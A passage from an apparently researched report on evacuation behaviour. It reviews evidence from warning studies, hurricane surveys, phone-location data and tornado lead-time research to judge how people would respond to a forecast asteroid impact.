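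Some parts of the model have stronger evidence than others. Most studies find that people who think themselves at greater risk are more likely to evacuate, although Lindell and Perry cite some in which perceived risk was unrelated to longer-term precautions, such as preparing a house for earthquakes. Lindell and Perry also expected cost and effort to deter people from taking precautions, but the correlations were small and not statistically significant. Those studies mostly covered cheap precautions, so they provide little evidence about whether people would leave home and work for a week. Savitt and Ge (2019), in *Intra-family Decision Making in Disaster Evacuations*, note that the model has strong support as a list of what influences the decision but does not explain how members of a household negotiate it.

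### Where the extra time goes

Needham, Sorensen and colleagues, who estimate deaths from dam failures, divide the delay before people act into the time officials take to issue the warning, the time the warning takes to spread, and the time people take to start protecting themselves.

Much of the third part is milling, which means checking a warning with other people and sources before acting on it. People ring relatives, watch what the neighbours do, and compare channels. Milling helps people believe a warning, but it takes time. Mobilisation time, the time between deciding to leave and leaving, adds to the delay as people collect their children, pack, and secure the house. Milling and mobilisation can overlap, because one person can follow the news while another packs, so adding the two times together can overestimate the delay.

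Lindell and Perry report that people who believe they have more than the minimum time needed to get away spend the extra time looking for information and protecting their property. Mileti and Sorensen found that people make more attempts to confirm a warning when the lead time is longer. After the first ash and steam eruptions at Mount St Helens, many nearby residents listened to the radio for news four or more times a day. When a hazard has no forecast date, as with earthquakes, people tend to follow the subject passively until one happens.

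Planners usually represent the result as an S-shaped curve of the share of evacuees who have left by each hour. A few households go at once. Most need several things to happen first, such as hearing the warning, reaching relatives and packing the car, and because those delays partly average out, their departures cluster in the middle. Others go very late. A common form of the curve is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-r(t-h)}}$$

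where $F$ is the share of evacuees who have left by time $t$, $h$ is the time by which half have left, and $r$ sets how closely the departures bunch together. With $r$ at 0.2 per hour, the middle 80% leave over about 22 hours. At the peak, 5% of all evacuees leave in a single hour. If 100,000 people were leaving a town at 2.5 to a car, that would be 2,000 cars an hour, roughly what one motorway lane can carry.

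The timing of the midpoint matters a great deal:

| Half have left by | Still at home 6 hours before impact |
|---|---|
| 24 hours before impact | 3% |
| 18 hours before impact | 8% |
| 12 hours before impact | 23% |

If people choose their departure by counting back from the impact, a longer warning will not make them leave earlier. A household that plans to leave 18 hours ahead will do so whether the order came three days or ten days before the impact. Hurricane evacuees often behave this way. Lindell and Perry write that many wait until the last minute and fail to allow for bad weather and heavy traffic.

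People could be more likely to put off leaving before an asteroid impact than before a hurricane. Rising wind and rain push some people out before a hurricane, but an approaching asteroid would not bring bad weather or close roads. Everyone would also know the exact arrival time and could plan their departure around it. People who left late would delay one another on the roads.

Any estimate of how much stronger the pull would be is a guess. Lindell and Perry (2012) found no research on how long people take to decide, and they judged that models predict whether households leave better than when they leave. Fu and Wilmot (2004) found that traffic software either applied a default curve or required the user to supply the departure times. They instead modelled households as deciding repeatedly whether to leave as the storm approaches. Hasan (2013), in *A random parameter hazard based model*,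 lists this approach among the few attempts to explain evacuation timing by behaviour.

### Why people put off acting

In *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017), Robert Meyer, a marketing professor who studies decisions about risk, and the economist Howard Kunreuther explain more generally why people prepare too little for disasters. They blame six habits of mind: thinking only of the near future, forgetting past disasters, optimism, inertia, simplifying the facts, and copying other people.

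Present bias, the special weight people give to today over any later time, could explain why they delay acting on a warning. Ordinary discounting, in which people value a later benefit slightly less than an immediate one, is too weak to explain the delay. At 5% a year, a loss three weeks away weighs only 0.3% less than a loss today, and one eight years away about a third less. Neither difference is enough to make a reasonable person ignore a threat to their life.

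Suppose a household gives any cost that falls after today only 70% of its weight. Leaving today would cost it 100 units of money and trouble. Leaving tomorrow would cost 120, because traffic will be worse and hotels fuller, but today that feels like 84, so the household waits. The next day, it compares 120 for leaving immediately with 140 for leaving a day later, which feels like 98, and waits again. It leaves only when another day's delay would cost much more, usually close to the deadline.

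Last-minute departures fit this account, but they can also be sensible. Households, like officials, can gain by waiting for a better forecast. A family that expects astronomers to rule out an impact on its town tomorrow has good reason to stay tonight, provided that the roads will still be clear. Departure time alone does not distinguish that family from one that is putting off an unpleasant job. If the new forecast still showed the town at risk, the first family would leave, while the second might keep delaying.

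Field evidence supports inertia and copying more directly. Lindell and Perry cite evidence that people routinely keep treating their surroundings as normal despite signs that they are not. They also report that other people's behaviour can significantly influence evacuation decisions, and that seeing neighbours pack their cars can prompt a household to consider leaving. By the same logic, a street where nobody is packing would encourage people to stay, and almost every street would be like that on the first day of a long warning. However, the studies cannot fully separate copying from shared circumstances, because neighbours hear the same warnings and live at similar distances from the coast.

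Mileti and Sorensen describe people who understand and believe a warning but assume that the disaster won't happen to them. Early in an asteroid warning, this optimism would usually be right, because any one town on the corridor would face a tiny risk. It becomes a mistake only if people remain optimistic after the corridor has narrowed and still includes their town.

Lindell and Perry conclude that poor responses to disasters come more often from inadequate information than from faulty reasoning. If they are right, that is good news for planners, who can improve a message more easily than they can change how people think.

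Very long warnings might bring problems of their own. SpaceNews reported on a workshop in California in April 2002 where social scientists discussed how society would respond to an asteroid threat. They feared that an impact many years away would fall outside institutions' planning periods, that ridicule would discourage serious preparation, and that interest groups would have time to organise against whatever was proposed. They presented these as possibilities and knew of no comparable event to check them against.

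### Panic is rare and delay is common

Many people who write about asteroids worry that a warning will cause panic. A paper on asteroid communication by Emanuelli and co-authors lists managing panic among the critical tasks. *Debunking the Panic Myth and What It Means for NEO Communication Strategies* (Karl, 2023) collects several such examples and compares them with research on past disasters. It contains no new data and relies heavily on Mileti's *Public Response to Disaster Warnings*, written for the Secure World Foundation, an organisation concerned with the use of space.

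The disagreement is partly about what to call panic. Running from a burning building is often the most sensible thing to do, so a fleeing crowd is not evidence of irrational behaviour. In a stricter sense, panic means people competing to save themselves, and it needs very specific conditions. People have to be in a confined space, have a way out, and be convinced that they will die if they do not reach it. Karl counts four conditions but describes only these three. Mileti and Sorensen give what may be the fourth, that the exits cannot take everyone in time. Even when all of these conditions hold, people seldom panic.

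People in danger usually look for familiar people and places. Karl cites research in which being apart from loved ones was more stressful than physical danger, and in which groups of friends and relatives responded slowly to early warnings and waited for each other before leaving. This is often kind, but it delays evacuation, so planners have a practical reason to reunite families early, for instance by closing schools before they order an evacuation.

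The belief that people will panic can do harm. During Hurricane Carla, which hit Texas in 1961, the state government decided against a general evacuation warning, partly because it feared panic, and left the decision to local governments. Fear of looting can also keep residents at home.

These findings apply well to the first days of an asteroid warning, when people would have space, time and several ways out, but less well to the last hours. Mileti argues that it is almost impossible to convince people before the event that they are certain to die, because most need to see others dying first. People who stay for a hurricane or flood can reasonably hope to survive, but astronomers with a precise forecast could say that nobody at a given place would survive past a given minute. People stuck in traffic near that place with an hour left would meet most of the conditions for panic, and the field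 studies provide little evidence about people in that situation.

Too many people can also evacuate without anyone panicking. In a shadow evacuation, people leave although nobody told them to. Their individual choices are reasonable, but the extra traffic can block the roads for those in the most danger.

### Claims that are too strong

In their 1990 review, Mileti and Sorensen wrote that panic follows a warning only in very rare circumstances. They also thought false alarms would obviously reduce the response if they were frequent and unexplained and responding was expensive. According to Karl's summary of a later paper, Mileti claimed more categorically that warnings have never caused panic and that people will not start ignoring warnings after a false alarm as long as someone explains it.

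The earlier version of the claim is easier to defend. The review found little evidence that false alarms harm later responses, which is weaker than evidence that they do not. Tornado casualty statistics allow a more direct test, and they give reason to doubt the flat claim that false alarms do no harm. Mileti and Sorensen's main example is that Americans tolerate a false-alarm ratio of 70% in hurricane evacuations, but that ratio measures how often officials were wrong and does not show that everyone was still willing to leave.

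If 70% of evacuations are unnecessary, there are about two unnecessary evacuations for each necessary one, but the ratio for asteroids could be far higher. If officials evacuated towns whenever the chance of an impact there reached 2.3%, the cost-loss threshold in the central European example, there would be about 42 unnecessary evacuations for each necessary one. Impacts are so rare that hardly any town would go through this twice, but people would hear about evacuations elsewhere. But astronomers can explain a miss unusually well, because they can give the asteroid's orbit and the distance by which it missed.

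The later paper also advises officials never to stop repeating a warning. Mileti and Sorensen agreed that people can hardly hear too many warnings in a short emergency, but added that constant repetition without new information may be counterproductive in a long one. With weeks or months before an impact, officials would do better to publish updates on a fixed schedule and add others when the forecast changes.

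### What a warning should say

The advice on wording has held up better, and emergency managers use it widely. A warning should give its source, the hazard, the location, the time and guidance on what to do. Practitioners call this checklist the "Mileti Model", according to *The Legacy of Dennis S. Mileti*.

Guidance on what to do matters most in a warning, and Mileti and Sorensen want it to be concrete. "Get to high ground" fails because high ground for one person may be low ground for another, so they suggest "ground higher than the top of City Hall". The warning should also give a deadline for finishing the action. People outside the danger area will hear it too, so officials should tell them that they are safe and why. The warning should come from a group that includes scientists, officials and a trusted organisation such as the Red Cross, because no single spokesperson is credible to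 everyone.

Officials often keep warnings short for fear of confusing people. Mileti and Sorensen argue that a short warning sends people elsewhere for the missing facts, which prolongs milling. Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2017), in *Milling and Public Warnings*, tested this by giving people messages of different lengths. The longer ones made people less inclined to look for more information. The study measured intentions, so it does not show how much time a longer message would save in a real emergency.

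For the central European impact, officials could apply this advice by saying: "The asteroid will strike at 3:40 pm on Thursday. We cannot yet tell how powerful the explosion will be, so we have added a safety margin to the zones. If you live within 55 kilometres of the impact point, leave by noon on Wednesday. If you live between 55 and 190 kilometres away, either leave by noon on Wednesday or be in a reinforced basement by 2 pm on Thursday. If you live farther away, stay where you are and keep away from windows." The warning would need a map and a list of streets, because the impact point is in a forest and few people would know how far they live from it.

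Two deadlines might also reduce the rush at the end. If officials gave each district its own departure time, people would no longer all time their departure by the impact. Mileti's finding that people respond better when they know when to start and when to finish supports the idea, but does not show they would keep to a deadline set two days early.

Consistency would be harder to achieve. As an example of inconsistency, Mileti and Sorensen describe officials who tell parents to evacuate but keep their children at a school in the danger zone. In an asteroid warning, the forecast itself would keep changing. An impact probability that rises for weeks and then drops to zero looks contradictory to anyone who does not know why it happens. Mileti and Sorensen recommend that each update repeat what the last one said and explain what has changed and why.

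The hardest advice to follow is to sound certain about an uncertain event. Mileti suggests that officials be open about the facts but tell people firmly what to do. For a tsunami, they would say that they cannot know whether the wave will arrive, but that all the experts agree it is likely enough for everyone to leave now. This works if people accept that a danger can be worth fleeing even when it probably will not happen.

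Astronomers can agree that an asteroid has a 5% chance of hitting, but they have no special authority on whether that risk justifies an evacuation. If officials presented the evacuation order as a scientific conclusion, a miss would look like a scientific mistake and damage trust in the next forecast. A mayor or minister would have to say openly that the decision was theirs, while astronomers confirmed the probability.

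## Hurricanes: who leaves after days of warning

A hurricane forecast gives people days of notice and identifies the stretch of coast in danger, and officials usually then order people to leave. American researchers have surveyed households after these storms since the 1960s. In 1991 Earl Baker, a geographer at Florida State University, reviewed 15 studies of 12 hurricanes and concluded that an official notice was the strongest predictor of whether a household left. People were also more likely to leave if they lived on low ground, on a barrier island or in a mobile home, if they believed they were in danger, if the storm was severe, or if they saw neighbours leaving and businesses closing. Age, income and other personal characteristics made no consistent difference.

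### What predicts leaving

Researchers have since pooled the surveys by meta-analysis, which averages the results of separate studies and gives more weight to the larger ones. *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) covered 38 studies of responses to real hurricane warnings and 11 of what people said they would do in an imagined storm. Its strong predictors of evacuation match Baker's: official warnings, living in a mobile home or a risk area, worsening weather, other people's behaviour, and expecting severe personal harm. *Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (Huang, 2014) sets out in full an earlier version with 35 studies of real storms, including the size of each effect. *Factors Associated with Hurricane Evacuation* (Karaye and colleagues, 2021) pooled 36 studies published between 1999 and 2018, with 33,858 respondents in all,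 and left out imagined storms.

The table below gives average correlations, which can range from −1 to 1. If half of the people in a survey received an evacuation order and half of all those surveyed left, the correlation equals the difference between the evacuation rates of people with and without an order. A correlation of 0.36 would then mean that 68% of people with an order left, compared with 32% of people without one.

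| Average correlation with leaving (95% interval) | Huang | Karaye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Official warning or order | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.42) | 0.18 (−0.02 to 0.37) |
| Other people leaving | 0.32 (0.24 to 0.40) | −0.07 (−0.17 to 0.03) |
| Living in a mobile home | – | 0.31 (0.21 to 0.41) |
| Expecting death or injury | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.32) | – |
| General sense of risk | – | 0.18 (0.10 to 0.26) |
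| Living in a risk area | 0.17 (0.09 to 0.24) | – |
| Being a woman | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.14) | 0.05 (0.00 to 0.09) |
| Owning the home | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | −0.03 (−0.12 to 0.06) |
| Earlier hurricane experience | 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.09) | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05) |
| Education | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.03) |

Both analyses put personal characteristics near zero. They disagree about orders and about neighbours.

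The analyses disagree about evacuation orders partly because they handle differences between storms differently. Huang's interval accounts only for sampling error, so it shows that the average is well above zero but not that an order works equally well every time. A separate calculation in the dissertation puts the correlation in most individual settings between 0.16 and 0.57. Karaye and colleagues include that variation in their interval, which makes it much wider. Chance would explain only about 1% of the variation among their 13 studies of orders, and storm strength, region and year of publication did not explain the rest. An order probably matters a great deal on average, but a planner cannot predict from these surveys how well the next one will work.

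The results on neighbours are harder to reconcile. In all eight studies in Huang's analysis, people who saw others leaving were more likely to leave, but the average association across the 12 studies that Karaye and colleagues used was slightly negative. The two analyses may have sorted similar survey questions differently. Huang counts seeing people leave separately from relying on their advice, which had a correlation of only 0.11 with evacuating.

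Huang also surveyed households in Louisiana and Texas after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005. Among people who expected similar damage, official warnings raised the chance of leaving. Huang attributes this to some people following an order without working out what the storm would do to them. This fits Lindell and Perry's point that a credible source can shorten the decision.

In studies of imagined hurricanes, the correlation between leaving and the strength of the storm was 0.31, compared with 0.07 in real ones. For official warnings it was 0.15, compared with 0.36. People who imagine a hurricane expect to decide by its strength, but in real hurricanes they respond much more to an order. The difference for strength is partly due to study design. Everyone surveyed after a single hurricane faced the same storm, so its strength can hardly explain why some left and others stayed, whereas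 a researcher who invents storms can vary the category from 1 to 5. This problem does not apply to orders. Of the 15 predictors measured in both kinds of study, only eight correlated with leaving in the same direction.

Five of the survey studies asked about earlier evacuations that had proved unnecessary, and in four of them people who had been through one were less likely to leave. The average correlation was only −0.06, and its interval includes zero, so any effect of one or two unnecessary evacuations is small. Frequent storms may also wear people down. *Hurricane fatigue* (Melendez, 2026) reports experts' view that repeated threats lead some Floridians to freeze, tune out the warnings or refuse to go.

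### How many people follow an order

Hurricane Ian struck south-west Florida in September 2022 as a category 4 storm. *Influence of COVID-19 Conditions on Resident Evacuation Behavior During Hurricane Ian* (Paxton, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,195 Floridians in the months afterwards, which compared the county and evacuation zone each person reported with the official orders. Of the 1,043 who lived in a mandatory zone, 67.6% left. The result was similar in a survey after Hurricane Irma in 2017, when 31% of people who had received a mandatory order stayed.

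Of the 338 people who stayed in Hurricane Ian's mandatory evacuation zones, 63 did not know about the order. If all 63 had known and left, compliance would have risen only to 73.6%. Most of the others presumably knew that officials wanted them to leave.

About 8% of the sample did not know whether they lived in a flood or evacuation zone. The true share in Florida is probably higher, because the researchers recruited through email and social media. Of their respondents, 77% had a college degree, compared with about 32% of the state's adults. Roxane Cohen Silver, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, found similar confusion before Irma. Her team questioned more than 1,600 Floridians in the 60 hours before landfall and again four to six weeks later, so people first described their risk before they knew how the storm would turn out. Silver writes on PreventionWeb that some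 people's view of their own evacuation risk did not match the areas agencies considered most dangerous. People's sense of their own risk was the strongest predictor of leaving, so a mistake about the zone could keep someone at home.

People can also misjudge which hazard is most likely to kill them. When Paxton and colleagues asked people to rate their concern from 0 to 4, respondents gave the storm's category 3.11 and its wind speed 2.99, but storm surge, the seawater that wind drives ashore, only 1.96. In Florida, surge caused 41 of Hurricane Ian's 66 direct deaths and wind caused four.

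### Does nearly everyone leave before a category 5 storm?

Robertson and colleagues' limit on acceptable risk relies on a statistical model in which nearly everyone leaves before a category 5 hurricane. Several recent storms provide a rough check of this model because they reached category 5 at sea while people were deciding whether to leave.

| Storm | Category at peak and at US landfall | People counted | Share who left |
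|---|---|---|---|
| Irma, 2017 | 5, then 4 | Survey respondents under a mandatory order | 69% |
| Dorian, 2019 | 5, then 1 | Phones in mandatory zones in Florida | 12% |
| | | Phones in mandatory zones in South Carolina | 27% |
| | | Phones in mandatory zones in Georgia | 39% |
| Ian, 2022 | 5, then 4 | Survey respondents in mandatory zones | 68% |
| Milton, 2024 | 5, then 3 | Net fall in population, Zone A | nearly 40% |
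| | | Net fall in population, three beach towns | 81% to 93% |

The Dorian shares come from phone records analysed in *Can visits to certain businesses help predict evacuation decisions in real time?* (Anyidoho, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In Florida, phone users in mandatory evacuation zones were no more likely to leave than those in voluntary zones, 13% of whom left. Dorian turned north and stayed off the state's coast, so many residents may have waited and then found they had no need to go.

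CrisisReady (2024), a research group that maps people's movements in disasters, compared the number of people in each area with the number there before Hurricane Milton. By the evening of landfall, the population had fallen by nearly 40% in Zone A, which officials evacuate first, and by about 10% in Zone B. It fell by 93% in St. Pete Beach, 86% in Treasure Island and 81% in Siesta Key, all on barrier islands. In Harvard's *Amid Hurricane Milton's devastation, a sliver of good news* (2024), Satchit Balsari of Harvard Medical School estimates that 80% to 90% of people evacuated from some key mandatory zones and 45% to 50% from areas further inland.

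So nearly everyone can leave, but the highest evacuation rates come from small places with an obvious danger. People in the beach towns had another reason to leave, because Hurricane Helene had flooded the same coast about two weeks earlier. Some had not yet returned to their damaged homes. Balsari thinks a disaster in living memory makes people more likely to leave. But Huang's average correlation between earlier experience and evacuation is close to zero, perhaps because people whose houses were spared by a past storm are more inclined to stay next time.

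A defender of the model could answer that none of these storms was still a category 5 when it reached the American coast. Only four category 5 hurricanes have struck the US mainland since records began, so there are few cases to study. Hurricane Melissa, which hit south-west Jamaica on 28 October 2025, adds a case from outside the US. Its winds were about 185 miles per hour, far above the category 5 threshold of 157, and it approached so slowly that forecasters could warn of it for days. The government ordered people out of several low-lying coastal communities, and some residents told reporters that they would not go. Interviews do not give a compliance rate, but they show that some people refuse to leave even when the forecast is this bad.

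Planners can more realistically start by assuming that about two-thirds of people will leave, rather than nearly everyone, and that the share will be higher where people can see how exposed they are. If a third of the 800,000 people in the inner zone of the central European impact stayed, about 260,000 would remain.

### When people leave

Milton made landfall on the night of Wednesday 9 October 2024. Phone data from late on Monday already showed people moving inland from the coast around Tampa Bay. On Tuesday, Andrew Schroeder of the aid organisation Direct Relief warned that anyone who wanted to be out before Wednesday should be well under way, according to Direct Relief's *As Hurricane Milton Closes In, Population Data Show Slow Evacuations* (2024). In CrisisReady's data, the population of Zone A fell to 25% below normal and then to nearly 40% below, so more than a third of the total fall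 came as the storm closed in.

Hurricane Isaias, the first Atlantic hurricane of 2026, is a smaller example. It formed late in the season, and by 8 October the governors of Florida and Alabama had declared states of emergency (FireRescue1, *Hurricane Isaias approaches Gulf Coast, prompting evacuations*, 2026). *Hurricane Isaias prompts evacuation orders for Florida, Alabama counties* (ABC News, 2026) describes orders for several counties. On the morning of 9 October, people in Navarre Beach, on a barrier island in the Florida Panhandle, were still deciding whether to leave. Some were following the orders and others were "hunkering down" (WSB-TV, *Hurricane Isaias*, 2026). The storm weakened from category 3 to category 2 that afternoon and came ashore later in the day near Destin, east of Navarre Beach (Miller, *Hurricane Isaias makes landfall as extreme winds, heavy rain blast the Gulf*,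 2026). Anyone who had stayed in the hope of a weaker storm was therefore partly right.

Longer notice seems to spread departures out more than it raises the share of people who leave. Irma threatened Florida for most of a week, and evacuees reported leaving fairly evenly over several days. Lee County, where Ian came ashore, issued its mandatory orders only about 32 hours before landfall. Yet compliance was almost the same in the survey samples for the two storms. In Huang's meta-analysis, expecting the hurricane to arrive quickly had almost no correlation with leaving (−0.01) across three studies of real storms, and only about 5% of people who stayed gave lack of time as the reason.

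None of this evidence isolates the effect of warning time. The Ian survey covers the whole affected part of Florida, not only the county with the late order. The storms also differed in track and size, and volunteers may behave differently from other residents. In the Katrina and Rita surveys, expecting a rapid arrival did affect people's decisions, and Huang suggests that late changes of track made them afraid of being caught on the road. The evidence also covers only warnings of about a day and a half to about five days. It cannot show what three weeks would do, and in the last few hours lack of time would certainly stop people who wanted to leave.

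Researchers know less about when people leave than about whether they leave. Because few studies had examined timing, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) returned to the records of 1,036 households from Katrina and Rita in *Factors Affecting Households' Evacuation Departure Timing*. According to Anyidoho and colleagues, current models can estimate the total evacuation rate for a future hurricane to within 10 percentage points, a county's rate to within 10 to 15, and the departure curve to within several hours. An error of several hours matters little four days before an impact, but it could leave thousands of cars on the road when the asteroid hits.

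### What phone and traffic data add

Phone records cover far more people than surveys and do not depend on people's memories or their willingness to answer. On 5 September 2017, five days before Irma reached Florida, the radio host Rush Limbaugh told listeners that official hurricane warnings served a climate-change agenda. Long, Chen and Rohla (2020), in *Political storms*, used location data from 2.7 million smartphones in Florida and Texas to test whether likely Trump voters behaved differently from likely Clinton voters afterwards.

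Researchers identified each phone owner's home from where the phone spent the night and estimated the owner's politics from the precinct's 2016 vote. They counted owners as evacuees if they spent more than 24 hours at least 100 metres from home around the time of the alert. Before Irma, 34% of likely Trump voters left, compared with 45% of likely Clinton voters. The gap remained among people who lived within 150 metres of each other, so differences in flood risk or local orders cannot easily explain it. It did not appear before Hurricanes Matthew and Harvey, or in the two days before Limbaugh's broadcast. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Amid Unfounded 'Hurricane Skepticism,' Trump Voters Were Less Likely to Evacuate*, the gap was widest on 6 and 7 September, when Google searches for Limbaugh and the hurricane peaked.

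The timing is good evidence that public scepticism changed what people did, although the researchers could not observe who heard the broadcast or how any individual voted. News outlets also spread the remarks well beyond Limbaugh's audience. The divide opened within about a day, which shows how quickly a forecast can become a partisan matter. Limbaugh also evacuated, two days after the broadcast.

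Other phone studies look for early signs of who will leave, which officials could use while a storm approaches. Anyidoho and colleagues followed 37,501 phones through Dorian, Ida (2021) and Ian. People who visited a petrol station in the days before landfall were more likely to leave, and people who visited a grocery, hardware or pet shop or a pharmacy were more likely to stay. Officials could therefore estimate compliance a day or two ahead, in time to send buses or repeat the order. *Constructing Evacuation Evolution Patterns and Decisions Using Mobile Device Location Data* (2021) reconstructed the Irma decisions of 807,623 phone users in Florida. Its predictions improved considerably when they included how many trips each person normally made and over how wide an area.

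These data have gaps that matter for safety. Most come from people who have allowed an app to record their location, which excludes anyone without a smartphone. *Evacuation destination choices during Hurricane Ian* (2026) starts from the 9.2 million devices left after the researchers removed every device with fewer than 150 recorded positions. This filter makes movements easier to trace but probably excludes many older people, who tend to use their phones less. Nearly two-thirds of the people Ian killed were 65 or older.

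Estimates of how many people evacuated also depend on how evacuation is defined and measured. A count of everyone who spends a night 100 metres from home includes people who went to a neighbour's sturdier house. A net fall in population misses people who left while others arrived. The files that Anyidoho and colleagues used place homes only within a census block group, an area of several hundred households or more, so a home near the edge of an evacuation zone can be assigned to the wrong side. Li, Qiang and Cervone, in *Using human mobility data to detect evacuation patterns in hurricane Ian*, worked from weekly totals, which can show whether an area emptied but not on which day.

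Road sensors are the best source on when people leave. *Evacuation Traffic Prediction for Dynamic Transportation Networks over Multiple Hurricanes* (2026) uses hourly traffic counts from Florida highways over ten days each for hurricanes Debby, Helene and Milton in 2024. The counts don't show whether a driver was obeying an order, fleeing without one or going to buy plywood, and none of these sources records why people stayed.

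### People who cannot easily go

Some people want to leave but lack the means. PreventionWeb's *Do I stay or do I go?* lists work, relatives with special needs, pets, transport and savings among the practical considerations. The meta-analysis appears to show that few of these matter. Huang found that the correlation between income and leaving averaged only 0.01 across 27 results from real storms. Worries about expense, traffic and looters had no clear effect either, although few studies asked about them. Only expected disruption to work had a clear negative correlation with leaving (−0.07), and 7% to 10% of people who refused to leave gave their job as the reason.

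An obstacle that affects few households can be serious for them and still have a correlation near zero with leaving. If 5% of households have no car, and 40% of those leave compared with 60% of the rest, the correlation between having a car and leaving is only about 0.09, even though households without a car are a third less likely to leave. Surveys probably also miss many of the people who had the most trouble leaving.

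After Hurricane Katrina, a team led by David Eisenman interviewed 58 people in Houston's largest shelters, 93% of whom had left only after the storm hit. *Communication about environmental health risks*, a review that describes the interviews, reports that physical capacity, perception of risk and trust shaped their decisions, and that some thought the authorities had framed the warnings to benefit affluent neighbourhoods. Those who lacked the means to leave often lacked trust as well, but the interviews can't be used to estimate how common these problems were, because nearly everyone in the sample had stayed until the storm hit.

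Pets keep many people at home. Half of the Ian respondents told Paxton and colleagues that having a pet played a significant role in their decision, while only 4% gave COVID-19 as their main reason for staying. An earlier study, *Individual hurricane evacuation intentions during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that the main obstacle to leaving for coastal Floridians was hotel costs in 2019 and the virus in 2020. Balsari reports that elderly people and residents of strongly built homes were more likely to stay through Milton. Staying may be sensible for a healthy person on an upper floor of a concrete building, but it is much less so for a frail person who will need medical care when the power fails.

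The cost of evacuating also depends on where people go. After Ian, 27.1% of all respondents had gone to friends, relatives or another place, 14.9% to hotels and only 2.1% to public shelters. If an asteroid evacuation emptied a whole region, many people's nearest relatives could also be inside the zone, so more people would have to pay for a hotel.

Even people with money can run short of fuel. *Fuel shortages during hurricanes*, a study of petrol stations that ran dry during the Irma and Florence evacuations, reports that people downloaded the fuel-finding app GasBuddy about 300,000 times before Irma, compared with 30,000 on a typical day.

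### The costs of leaving

In September 2005, three weeks after Katrina, Hurricane Rita headed for the Texas coast as a category 5 storm. At least 2.5 million people left the Houston area, and many sat in stationary traffic in the heat for most of a day. About 107 people died in the evacuation, including 23 nursing home residents whose bus caught fire near Dallas. The hurricane weakened and came ashore further east. *Hurricanes Routinely Threaten the Texas Coast* (Bruess 2026) ranks the Houston evacuation among the worst-executed mass evacuations in American history.

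If 2.5 million people evacuated, the 107 deaths in Rita's evacuation amount to about 43 per million, or 1 in 23,000. Some estimates put the number as high as 3.7 million, which would lower the rate to 29 per million. Either rate is far above the one-in-a-million risk that Robertson and colleagues used to draw their evacuation boundary. For someone in a good basement just outside the inner zone of the European impact, leaving in traffic like Rita's would be roughly 30 to 40 times as dangerous as staying. Leaving would still be far safer than staying for the 800,000 people inside the zone, but at Rita's death rate between 23 and 34 of them would die on the way, more than the 17 deaths that Robertson and colleagues expect from the impact after a full evacuation.

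Rita's traffic was so bad largely because of shadow evacuation, in which people leave without being told to. Only about a fifth to a quarter of Houston's residents live in an evacuation zone. Shadow evacuation was also common in later storms. Among survey respondents who said they were under no mandatory order, about 20% left before Ian and 46% before Irma. In September 2022, three days before Ian hit, Florida's emergency management director, Kevin Guthrie, told residents to stay where they were for now and reminded them that more than 2 million people had left unnecessarily before Irma, according to WGCU (2022).

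If 20% of the people in the outer zone of the central European impact left by car, as happened before Hurricane Ian, about 2.8 million extra people would be on the roads, more than three times the number who must leave. Officials would have to persuade millions of people to stay at home while persuading their neighbours to leave.

Gellman et al. estimate that hurricane evacuations cost, on average, about a tenth of the value of the lives lost to the storms. For some weaker storms with high evacuation rates, the cost exceeds the full value of the lives lost. The estimate is conservative because it leaves out expenses such as hotels. It does not show that too many people left, since nobody knows how many evacuees would have died if they had stayed.

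### How an impact would compare

A forecast impact with a few days' notice would resemble a hurricane in the ways that matter most to officials, who would have a map, a deadline and the power to order people out. Of the influences on whether people leave, evacuation orders have the strongest evidence. People tend to pay too much attention to the centre of a hurricane's forecast cone. The official track graphics for Hurricane Ian centred on the St. Petersburg area both 48 and 24 hours ahead, but the storm came ashore at the cone's southern edge. Residents near the ends of an asteroid's risk corridor could also focus too much on its centre, although the corridor would shrink much faster than a hurricane's cone.

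Other findings from hurricanes apply less well to an asteroid impact. Coastal counties publish their evacuation zones years ahead, and some residents still do not know theirs. Residents would have only a few days to learn the zone for an impact. People in mobile homes leave because they know their walls will not hold, but few people know how well their house would withstand a blast. An impact would also lack visible storm conditions, which had a correlation of 0.17 with leaving in Huang's analysis. People would still see neighbours leaving and shops closing, and officials could add to those signs by closing public offices.

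Lack of experience with asteroid impacts may matter less than it seems, since people who have been through hurricanes are no more likely to leave than people who have not. Hurricanes and impacts differ more in the danger of staying. Officials ordered about 2.5 million people to leave before Hurricane Ian. If a third of them stayed, as in the survey, their risk of death was roughly 1 in 12,000, even if all 66 direct deaths in Florida were among them. Many people who ignored an order and came to no harm will have concluded that they were right. Near the centre of a large airburst, almost nobody who stayed would survive.

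## Tornadoes: whether more minutes of warning save more lives

Tornadoes are a better test than hurricanes of whether longer warnings save lives. Hurricanes are a poor test because few strike in any one year and nearly all come with days of notice. About 1,200 tornadoes touch down in the United States each year, some with no warning and others with more than half an hour. Federal records give the lead time and the death toll, so researchers can compare deaths at different lengths of notice.

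The National Weather Service (NWS) tells people in a sturdy building to shelter in an inner room on the lowest floor, and people in cars or mobile homes to get into a sturdy building. A tornado is therefore a fair model for the outer zone of an impact, where a good basement is enough protection, but a poor one for the inner zone, where everyone has to leave.

### The first fifteen minutes

In *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (2008), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied more than 18,000 US tornadoes from 1986 to 2002, of which about 300 killed anyone. They grouped the tornadoes by lead time and compared the casualties in each group with those of tornadoes that struck without a warning. The usual model for counts of this kind is

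$$\text{expected deaths} = e^{\,b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + g_k}$$

where the $x$ terms describe the tornado and the place it hit, and $g_k$ is the effect of a lead time in group $k$, with zero for no warning. If $g_k$ is −0.51, the expected toll is 60% of what it would be without a warning.

The $x$ terms matter because the toll depends on many things besides the warning, including the tornado's strength, the hour and the month. Black and Ashley report in *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings* (2011) that expected deaths are about 70% higher on a weekend than on a weekday, presumably because more people are at home in weak buildings.

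Warnings reduced expected injuries by about 32% on average and by more than 40% at some lead times. Deaths also fell as the lead time rose to about 15 minutes, but at longer lead times the model's estimate of deaths was higher than with no warning.

### Why long warnings look deadly

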